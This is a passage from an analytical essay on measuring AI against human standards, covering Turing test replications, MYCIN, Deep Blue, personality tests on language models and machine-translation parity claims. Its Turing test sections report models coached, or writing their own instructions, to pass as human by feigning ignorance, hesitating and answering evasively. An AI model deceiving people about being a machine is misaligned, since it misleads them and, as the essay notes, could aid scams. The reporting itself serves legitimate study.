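Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers in fifteen-minute games, which nearly tripled the number of messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa had scored 65 per cent with online workers in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but the participants were different and the fall could be due to chance.

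Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected Finnish judges to identify it as a machine, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Thirty-six people played games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

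The two researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Hayes and Ford had warned against this design, which makes passing easier when fewer people take part. With 36 games, the usual margin of error is wide enough to include an accuracy of about two in three. The result shows that the judges had no great advantage over guessing, but a larger experiment might have found a modest one.

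The judges' explanations are more informative than the score. Sixteen judges, across 23 exchanges, cited colloquial language as evidence that an answer came from a person. They were right in two of those exchanges, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest. In earlier Finnish games, where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. Human outsiders stumble over local speech, but the model could write colloquial Finnish convincingly. These judges were relying on an outdated clue, which is an example of the moving endpoint. Judges who asked about personal experience, or probed known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

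### A difference that people miss

If a judge sees no difference between human and machine answers, there may be none. To check this, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written answers from people and GPT models to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. They showed the answers in pairs, one human and one machine, to more than 3,800 people. They also trained a simple statistical program to tell them apart by features such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

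The program separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. People did much worse, scoring 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's, on a scale where zero means guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks as the judge. It correctly associated dense punctuation and repetition with machines and typing errors with people.

So the information was there, and most human readers failed to use it. These were single written answers, so judges could not ask follow-up questions as they could in a conversation. A program's ability to recognise GPT-5's punctuation also doesn't show whether GPT-5 understood the stories. But the results show that a machine's success can depend on who judges it. GPT-5 would do far better with human judges than with another copy of itself as the judge. The same problem affects mixed groups. *Book your room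 in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions in which 17 people and 19 language models all judged one another, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

### Winning by being worse

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without giving it any new knowledge of the world. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* had already found that GPT-4's success ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on its instructions. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after testing five prompts and seven models to find the best combination. The score of 73 per cent therefore reflects both the model and a script written by people.

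Bergen suspects that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would require. The Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions, and added only that it should match the length of the human player's answer. The model wrote that it should leave sentences incomplete, hesitate slightly, forget details and reply evasively, and that it should avoid understanding everything "too quickly and perfectly".

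In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the Turing test a game about lying, at least for the models, and Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would. One of the judges' more reliable reasons for picking the human was that the person didn't know something any AI should know, so a model has to feign ignorance to win. This is a con artist's method, and it strongly supports Hayes and Ford's complaint about deception.

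The judges' questions also help show what the game measures. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures human-likeness. Researchers can study the questions and verdicts to find out which qualities judges respond to, which partly answers the charge of circularity. A pass is therefore evidence of human-like conversation, but little evidence that the system is human-level at anything else.

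Humans can fail the test too. In an earlier two-player version (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*), each judge talked to one witness for five minutes. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54 per cent of the time and real people were human only 67 per cent of the time.

### What a strict game is good for

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot defends Turing's game as a guard against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that may lack them. The rules partly support her view, because a judge in the three-player game knows that one player is a machine, can compare it directly with a person, and gets the answer wrong if she too readily attributes human traits to it. Someone chatting alone with a program has no such reason to avoid treating it as a friend.

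Gonçalves adds historical support, noting that Turing's 1950 game has a human player for comparison, while the tests Turing described in 1948, 1951 and 1952 do not. Gonçalves traces the idea that the genuine creature can expose its imitation to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had remarked that a real tortoise would soon find a mechanical one a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate.

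The results for ELIZA suggest that comparing a machine with a real person helps protect judges from being fooled. People attribute human qualities to ELIZA, but judges picked it as the human in fewer than a quarter of the five-minute games. The comparison does not protect judges who are wrong about what machines can do, as the Finnish judges were about slang. How well it works also depends on how strictly the organisers run the game. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-player tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time, and Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 experiment, co-authored by Proudfoot, as producing different results from the recent passes.

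The sociologist Harry Collins offers another defence. He and his colleagues have used imitation games to study human groups, with an outsider trying to pass as a member and real members judging. As Segersven and Henttonen explain the approach, fluent conversation usually requires tacit knowledge that people pick up only by taking part in a community for a long time. A player who can answer whatever a member asks has therefore shown substantial social understanding, even if he has never done what the members do.

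People find such games hard. In earlier research, even second-generation Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns. Language models also fail some versions. In a test among rock climbers, a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Collins's argument is persuasive for games whose judges know what to ask, but it is less clear that the judges in the Finnish game did. ChatGPT 5.2 has not taken part in Finnish life, so its success might mean that text contains more tacit knowledge than sociologists supposed. It might also have succeeded because many judges were looking at commas and word endings, which take much less tacit knowledge to imitate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the game with judges who had learned to ignore slang.

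### Which objections reach Turing

If the game is a thought experiment, as Gonçalves holds, it needs no fixed number of judges and no pass mark. He also argues that Turing ruled out tricks. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating". In the 1950 paper he expected human-like mistakes to arise from learning, without special coaching. Gonçalves concludes that nobody has ever staged a real Turing test. By that standard GPT-4.5's 73 per cent doesn't count, because its users had coached it for the test.

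This defence is too generous about deception. Turing expected the machine to get sums wrong on purpose, and the man in the parlour game already had to mislead the interrogator. So from the start the game required a con artist of the kind Hayes and Ford describe, even if Turing hoped that a learning machine would need little coaching.

The complaint about partial success mostly does not apply to Turing, because he asked how often judges would decide wrongly, and that frequency can rise by degrees. Hayes and Ford acknowledge that he would average over many conversations, but they misstate his figures. They describe a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time in conversations of about ten minutes. Turing's 70 per cent was the judges' score after five minutes, so the machine would need to succeed only 30 per cent of the time. Turing also offered engineers a method, contrary to what Whitby's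 other complaint might suggest. The last part of his paper recommends building machines that learn, but contest organisers left that part out when they took over the game.

In his 1950 paper, Turing asked for an "average" interrogator, and in a 1952 broadcast he added that the judges should not be experts on machines. Undergraduates and online workers both fit that description, yet they disagreed about LLaMa. Such vagueness does little harm in a rough forecast for the end of the century, but it matters a great deal if a laboratory wants to announce that its model has passed.

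Circularity is mainly a problem for people who use the game as a definition, and Hayes and Ford grant that Turing did not. But John McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking" in the preface to a collection they edited in the 1950s. Changing judges are a problem for anyone who needs a fixed standard of success, but Turing expected people's ideas about machines to change and made that part of his forecast. The difficulty of proving that no difference exists does affect his own argument, because he thought a win should settle doubts about whether a machine that works differently from a person can think. If the judges rely on typing errors, a win is only weak evidence that such a machine can think.

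Whitby blames later readers rather than Turing's paper, and the evidence supports him except on deception. His forecast was less accurate. He thought a machine would probably never succeed in the game, partly because it would have little practical use. The models that succeeded were general-purpose products that researchers had instructed to play the game. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost nearly two games in three but remained just as useful for other work, which supports Whitby's distinction between statues and tools. But a machine that can pass for a person also has uses. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that it would appeal to people who hope to persuade strangers to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

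## Achievements that the human standard conceals

Hayes and Ford argue that Turing's standard has led people to judge AI as a whole a failure and overlook its usefulness. A laboratory would have made the same mistake about GPT-4.5 if it had judged the program only by its failure in imitation games played without a persona.

If success means resembling a whole person, a program that does one thing superbly has not succeeded, because people can do many things. This part of Hayes and Ford's argument follows from the standard itself. They also claim that techniques tend to lose the name "AI" once they work, which is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence. If they are right, the field keeps only its unsolved problems, and outsiders who judge it by those see mostly failure.

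### Successes the field disowned

Expert systems are programs that apply specialists' knowledge, often written as if-then rules, to one kind of problem, such as choosing a drug for an infection. In 1995 Hayes and Ford called them "hugely successful as a technology", yet academics and customers widely thought they had somehow failed. Critics described them as "brittle", which Hayes and Ford took to mean that they worked only in their intended domain, a limit that few people would consider a fault in a dishwasher. Critics also called the programs idiot savants, and Hayes and Ford replied that they looked forward to owning several, for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

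Cameras, copiers, televisions, cars, battery rechargers and laptop operating systems also contained algorithms that used AI ideas, but manufacturers seldom advertised the products as intelligent. None of them could pass a Turing test or looked like a step towards passing one. According to Hayes and Ford, that is why people often did not call such work AI.

Hayes and Ford's third example is computer vision, the study of how machines can extract information from images. Researchers can define problems in vision and measure progress on them without planning to build a complete artificial person. Hayes and Ford suspect that vision and other subfields distanced themselves from AI because they needed methods that did not fit any kind of Turing test. They don't object to researchers narrowing their aims, but they reject the idea that doing so means leaving AI.

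Hayes and Ford's evidence on vision is thin. They speculate about researchers' motives without quoting any researchers, and growing fields often split for other reasons. They have better evidence that the human standard hurt AI's reputation. In 1994 Frederick Allen wrote in *The Atlantic* that traditional AI was "a backwater at best", partly because nobody had designed a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject. Hayes and Ford concede that he was right if the goal of AI was to pass the Turing test.

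### Where the border of the field runs

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the AI effect as a chorus of critics who respond to each new achievement by saying that it isn't thinking. The habit is older than computers. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's calculator astonished European academics some three hundred years ago, because arithmetic was then a rare intellectual ability. As late as the Second World War, people took fast mental calculation as a sign of talent. Hayes and Ford expected that people would come to see simultaneous translation as "merely mechanical" too.

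One explanation is pride. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the limits of real intelligence to keep humanity special. According to Hayes and Ford, the computer scientist Larry Tesler proposed defining AI as the part of computer science where things don't work properly yet. By that definition, a technique stops being AI once it becomes reliable, whether or not anyone feels threatened by it.

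Tesler's definition fits much of what Hayes and Ford report about the long dispute over the boundary between AI and the rest of computer science. AI researchers often developed techniques that mainstream computer science later adopted. Even one of the first compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run, appeared at a meeting on intelligent machines. Hayes and Ford attribute the dispute to AI being defined by the source of its inspiration, whereas most branches of computer science are defined by their methods.

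The border around AI could also exclude useful methods. In machine translation, people described a contest between "AI methods", which represented the meaning of a sentence explicitly, and statistical methods, which used large collections of text. Hayes and Ford thought this distinction made no technical sense. It would put today's language models, which are also statistical, outside AI.

Boundaries between fields also affect funding. The Stanford University team that built MYCIN, an expert system for treating infections, wanted to do research in both medicine and computing. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter by the team, medical agencies wanted a finished program to send to hospitals, while other funders accepted that the work still needed research. The team found nobody willing to pay for both. After the first three years, only the AI side received money, and the medical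 side, which was of more immediate use, largely stopped. This is what one would expect from Tesler's definition, but it is a single case, and the medical collaborators were leaving anyway.

Judging AI against a whole person can make past work look like failure, but the ambition to match one can also help a laboratory raise money. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that the money would support its work on AGI.

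### MYCIN and the specialists

The program MYCIN used a doctor's answers about a patient to recommend antibiotics, often before anyone had identified the organism responsible. In two early studies, experts approved of about 75 per cent of its advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the team, this seemed too low for a truly expert program. But nobody knew how a human expert would have scored. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that they applied different, perhaps stricter, criteria than they would have to a colleague.

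*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford and three less experienced people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, put all the prescriptions into one format and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated them without knowing that a program had written any of them.

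| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest approval rate, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the prescribers were statistically significant overall, but this was partly due to the student's poor score and does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The study also used only ten cases, and its written summaries may have favored a program that could not examine patients. The safe conclusion is that MYCIN's choices were about as acceptable as the specialists'.

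Experts disagreed with one another about some of MYCIN's failures. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four rejected the prescription and would have added a second drug.

The earlier result had looked disappointing beside an imaginary specialist with whom nearly every other specialist would agree. When the researchers measured actual specialists under the same conditions, the comparison revealed that the result was an achievement.

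Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders knew by then that doctors would probably reject it, for what *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* calls "mundane reasons". Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. The program also needed an expensive computer and covered only a few kinds of infection. In 1978 the team stopped developing it, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge outdated.

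The human model contributed to MYCIN's failure through the program's design, although no one seems to have turned MYCIN down because it fell short of a whole person. The team modelled the program on a consultant who advises other physicians, because doctors were used to consultants. Like a consultant, it asked for the facts it needed, so doctors could not begin with the ones they thought important. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that this put doctors in the position of asking a machine for help, which was hard to sell in medicine. Years later, Scientific American quoted the researcher Vimla Patel making a similar point about diagnostic programs: "Doctors don't want to lose control."

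For their next program, ONCOCIN, which helped to manage chemotherapy, the team replaced the interview with an electronic version of a form that doctors already had to fill in. This took five to seven minutes, and doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using the program on a limited scale in 1981. Cancer treatment also followed written protocols that were easier to turn into rules, which probably contributed to the program's use.

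### Deep Blue and AlphaFold

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People discussing machine intelligence had long treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but Scientific American notes that it suddenly mattered less after the match. Critics called Deep Blue's method brute force because the machine examined enormous numbers of positions, while a human master considers only a few.

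Deep Blue won under the ordinary rules of chess, so "brute force" is a weak complaint about how it played. The phrase is still a sound warning against concluding that the machine could think about other things. A person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and plan a journey, but Deep Blue's search did not enable it to do either. The match showed that a machine could play championship chess without such abilities.

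AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which organisers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so a program's score does not depend on whether it works the way a biochemist would. Many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and biologists recognised the achievement at once.

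AlphaFold probably fared better than Deep Blue because biologists wanted the protein structures themselves and could use them however the program had found them. Many people had followed Deep Blue's chess match mainly to learn whether a machine could think, and its win did not answer that question. An objective measure of success does not explain the difference, since Deep Blue had one too in the rules of chess. AlphaFold predicted a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it, but biologists could acknowledge this limit and still give it credit for the predictions.

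### What a failed test can hide

The human standard can also hide an ability when a machine fails a test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but the reason may be that they cannot yet control their hands well.

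Fairer conditions can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, his failure was much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

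Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to language models. They point out that researchers readily doubt whether a model's success reflects real competence, but seldom ask whether its failure reflects a lack of it. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating the human way of doing a task as the only one that counts. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of it, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means assuming that a model's competence is not genuine if it succeeds by a method unlike ours.

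Their clearest example of the first bias concerns grammar. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the man whom the children like feeds bark", each verb has to agree with the right noun, and the main verb, "bark", is far from its subject, "dogs". Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples as a rough equivalent. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people.

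A few examples may not exactly match the training people received, and they could have taught the models something as well as explaining the task. But the people had also had a chance to learn, so the first comparison could not show that people were better at this kind of grammar.

A defender of machines could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Models did well on the ordinary alphabet but worse when researchers scrambled its order. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models of the time did badly without tools.

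Millière and Rathkopf think the reply could explain the gap. They count an obstacle as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. It is debatable whether counting meets the second condition, since the solver has to work out which letter comes next in an unfamiliar order. One way to check is to remove the obstacle, as Nim's teachers did. If a model still fails when it can use a counting tool, the failure can't be blamed on counting.

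To illustrate the second bias, Millière and Rathkopf imagine two programs that add. One looks up answers in a huge table of memorised sums, and the other has learned a procedure that works for any numbers. The first program fails on any sum its table does not contain, so its builders cannot claim that it is very competent. The second can add, even if its procedure looks nothing like the one children learn at school. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue could play chess, because its search worked in positions that no one had played before.

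### When brittleness is a real defect

Hayes and Ford dismiss the charge of brittleness too quickly. They take the word to mean only that expert systems stuck to their intended jobs. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that hardly any expert systems had much human-level common sense and that many applications would require it, though he accepted that many useful programs did without it. In the 1984 version, he explained that this lack made the programs brittle, meaning difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned. A customer can be content with a narrow program and still be annoyed when each small extension takes months of work.

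MYCIN's history partly supports McCarthy. Its builders extended it from blood infections to meningitis. They also removed the medical knowledge and reused the reasoning program for other tasks, including engineering and tax advice. But specialists and programmers had to build each new set of rules largely by hand, which the team came to regard as the critical bottleneck. The method also suited diagnosis much better than planning.

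Common sense can matter within a program's intended scope too. McCarthy once mischievously entered into MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. Users who knew no medicine made similar errors by accident. An expert quoted in Scientific American worried that a medical program which recommended a barrel of penicillin by mistake would not detect that this was illogical. A doctor can usually catch such errors, so the danger is greatest when people rely on a program because they lack the expertise themselves.

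MYCIN's builders also found that rules good enough to treat patients were not good enough to teach students. They had assumed otherwise when they built a tutoring program called GUIDON around the rules. The rules left out the causes and strategies that would have made them understandable. A rule might connect an observation directly to a conclusion and skip the steps in between, which was enough for choosing a drug but not for a student who needed to know why. This evidence about what teaching requires led the team to stop regarding MYCIN's rules as all the knowledge an expert has.

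### Telling an unfair demotion from a justified one

One way to test a criticism of a machine is to restate it without mentioning people. "MYCIN accepts impossible information about patients" needs no rewording, and it describes a fault that matters to anyone who might use the program. Without the comparison to a doctor, however, "MYCIN isn't a real doctor" doesn't identify any problem with the program's prescriptions. Critics who want to compare a machine with people should test actual people under similar conditions.

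Critics who decide that a task never required intelligence should be able to say what they have learned about the task. After Deep Blue, they could say that search was enough to win at chess. That justified expecting less from other chess programs, but it did not diminish Deep Blue's victory. If critics have learned only that a machine has done the task, it is unfair to conclude that the task never required intelligence.

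Some critics called expert systems failures because each did only one job, though few other tools are expected to do more. Others complained that the programs were expensive to extend or that they accepted nonsensical input without warning. Those defects would have mattered even if nobody had hoped to build an artificial person.

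## Expectations drawn from human tests and human words

MYCIN prescribed for meningitis about as well as specialists did, but it accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient. A hospital that knew only how good the prescriptions were might have expected the program to detect the error, as a specialist would. The hospital would have overestimated MYCIN by assuming that a program with one human-level ability also has everything that normally accompanies that ability in people.

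### From the exam to the job

The reasoning is that people who pass this exam can usually do the job, and the machine has passed it, so the machine can probably do the job too.

The first step is true of people because the abilities an exam tests tend to come with many others that it doesn't. A law graduate who can answer questions about contracts has spent years reading cases and talking to other lawyers, and she knew long before that one can't quote from a document that doesn't exist. If 90% of law graduates who pass can do the job, that is a correlation within one population. The figure could be 90% or 20% among language models, which learned to answer the questions in a different way.

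Exams also reveal least about abilities that all candidates share. Examiners want to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so they gain nothing from a question everyone would get right. A bar examiner has little reason to check whether candidates can tell a case they have read from one they have just imagined. A machine may lack such an ability, and its exam result would not reveal the gap.

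Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, mention a Forbes article of March 2023 whose web address contains the claim that GPT-4 beats 90 per cent of lawyers trying to pass the bar. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, think that such results encourage misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI program had generated. The paper doesn't show that the lawyers trusted the program because of an exam score, so the case is weak evidence about what causes such trust, though it illustrates well an error that the exam would not have predicted.

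The second step can fail too, because a machine may pass without the ability the exam is meant to test. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers can work out the general solution to a type of intelligence-test question and write it into a program, much as Evans did with his ANALOGY program in the 1960s. The score then largely reflects the developer's intelligence. A language model's training data can also contain the test questions, so that the model can simply reproduce the answers.

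### What a human test is built to measure

Sühr and colleagues argue more fully against reading human traits into test scores. They imagine attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot's arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. Likewise, a personality test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has a personality. They call it an "ontological error" to treat that score as a measurement of the human trait.

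Their argument depends on how psychologists construct a test. They first choose some behaviour to explain and propose a set of underlying traits, such as the "Big Five" dimensions of personality. They write statements that should reflect those traits and ask a sample of the intended population, for example English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, how far they agree. Then they check statistically whether answers to statements about the same trait vary together, and revise the test until it works. The resulting scores are meaningful for members of that population. They may not be meaningful even for other people, which is why nobody uses the SAT, an American college admission test, to assess young children.

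Psychologists calibrated the test on people, so a language model's answers may not relate to the traits in the same way as people's answers do. The traits may also be the wrong ones to look for. Psychologists identified them by studying people, who have bodies and social lives, and the useful distinctions among language models could be quite different.

Psychologists have a way to check whether a test works equally well in two groups. In the simplest version, a person's answer to statement *i* is

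X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where ξ is the person's true level of the trait, α_i is a constant, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, called the loading, represents how strongly the trait affects the answer. The test has measurement invariance for a group *g* if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where *F* is the distribution of answers. In words, if two people have the same level of the trait, the chance of each answer should be the same for both, whichever group they belong to. Without this property, equal scores need not indicate equal levels of the trait.

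Sühr and colleagues tried this with the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. They found a loading of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36 per cent. When they gave the whole questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 per cent.

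This result is less decisive than it looks. The human answers varied because they came from 470 different people, while GPT-4's varied because a single program chooses its words with some randomness. If one person filled in the same questionnaire a hundred times, her answers might not show the Big Five pattern either. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 statements did not vary at all, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those statements out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that the test also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as by giving the model different personas.

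Their criticism of simpler comparisons is more convincing. Some researchers have found that a model's average personality scores are close to people's and have called the model human-like. But human averages on a five-point scale lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, and many statements are scored in reverse. If half the statements are, a program that always answers "agree a little" gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Its scores would look fairly typical of a person, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

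Claims to measure intelligence can be just as easy to confirm. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark, IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But the scores might agree only because large models with a lot of training data do better at everything. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

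### Can a human exam still be useful?

Sühr and colleagues discuss an opposing view from Moritz Hardt, a benchmark researcher who credits benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning. When researchers built new versions of two well-known image tests, programs' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. A benchmark can therefore show which of two programs is better even if nobody knows what trait it measures. Sühr and colleagues agree but say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a language model have not learned from the same data, so their ranking may change from one task to another.

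This reply protects their conclusion about comparing people with machines, but Hardt's point suggests a stronger objection. A law firm choosing software needs to know whether programs with higher bar exam scores also do better legal work, and it can find out by trying several. If they do, the exam is a useful test for machines even without measurement invariance, that is, even if it doesn't measure the same thing in programs as in people.

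The argument about hidden traits also applies better to personality than to skill. Agreeing that one is inventive is only a sign of open-mindedness, while correctly answering a question about tax law is a small part of a tax lawyer's work. A program that reliably answers new questions of that kind has that skill, no matter how the program acquired it.

The objection is a good reason to reject the recommendation in the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper, which is to abandon human exams altogether. But it doesn't justify inferring from a program's exam result that the program can do the job, because someone still has to establish for programs the correlation between exam results and job performance that examiners established for people.

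### Parity in translation

Machine translation has a longer record of such claims than most uses of AI. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that Microsoft's system had reached the quality of professional human translators on a standard set of news stories. Human raters scored individual sentences, and the researchers counted it as parity if the scores for the system and the professionals showed no statistically significant difference. Hayes and Ford had criticised this kind of criterion in the imitation game.

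The quality of a human translator's sentences is a good guide to the quality of the whole article, since a translator who gets the sentences right has normally read the article. A program that handles each sentence separately may translate a company's name in two different ways. Each sentence looks fine, but a reader of the article will think there are two companies. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) found that raters preferred human translations to machine translations more strongly when they compared entire documents than when they compared single sentences.

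Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined the claim the same year in *Attaining the Unattainable?* Some of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations from English. When Toral and colleagues counted only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence was against parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

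The dispute concerned a system from 2018, and its main lasting effect is a better test. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. In the 2025 evaluation, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers used whole documents originally written in the source language and employed professional annotators. For several kinds of text, they also chose documents because they would be hard to translate.

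Machine translations now often rank above human ones under these stricter conditions. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the WMT evaluations in which annotators mark every error in both the human "reference" translation and the machine translations. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year it came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

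In 2025, according to Kocmi and colleagues, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The Icelandic human translation was alone in the top group, 20 points ahead of the best machine translation, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Serbian one was in the fourth group.

These rankings also depend on which translators the organisers hire. In 2022 and 2023 the human version came first in every pair except Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's original claim. There it came twelfth of 16, and annotators found errors in 87 per cent of its segments. Machines did beat that translation, but it may have been a poor one. In 2025 different agencies supplied the translations for different languages, which could explain some of the contrast between Icelandic and Serbian.

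A machine that wins overall may not be better in every respect. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds machines ahead of the human reference on accuracy but clearly behind on fluency, which may matter more in a novel. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. A publisher who reads that machines have reached parity would need to know which texts and which of these respects the claim covers.

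Many automatic scoring programs still rely on the human translation being right, because they score a machine translation partly by comparing it with the human one. Kim and colleagues corrupted human translations by swapping names, for example replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. A good scoring program should detect that the new name contradicts the original text. Yet in roughly a quarter of cases, even the two most robust programs scored a machine translation higher against the corrupted version than against the correct one.

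The human standard for machine translation is becoming partly machine-made. For its 2026 evaluation, whose results are due in November, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. A corrected machine translation may well be better, but it can no longer be used to measure how well a person translates unaided.

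### Names that promise too much

People also form expectations from the words researchers use. In his 1976 article "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program to remember what it is for. McDermott warned that if she calls it UNDERSTAND, she may mislead many people, most of all herself, into thinking that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether she could still convince anyone that it understands. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, which in practice solved puzzles.

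Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the name of the whole field. She argues that using one name for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and translate creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn as flexibly as a person. She adds that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose. That is true of AlphaFold and Deep Blue but less true of recent language models. The best translator in the 2025 evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a general-purpose model. A wishful name sometimes becomes accurate later, but under McDermott's test someone would still have to demonstrate each ability separately.

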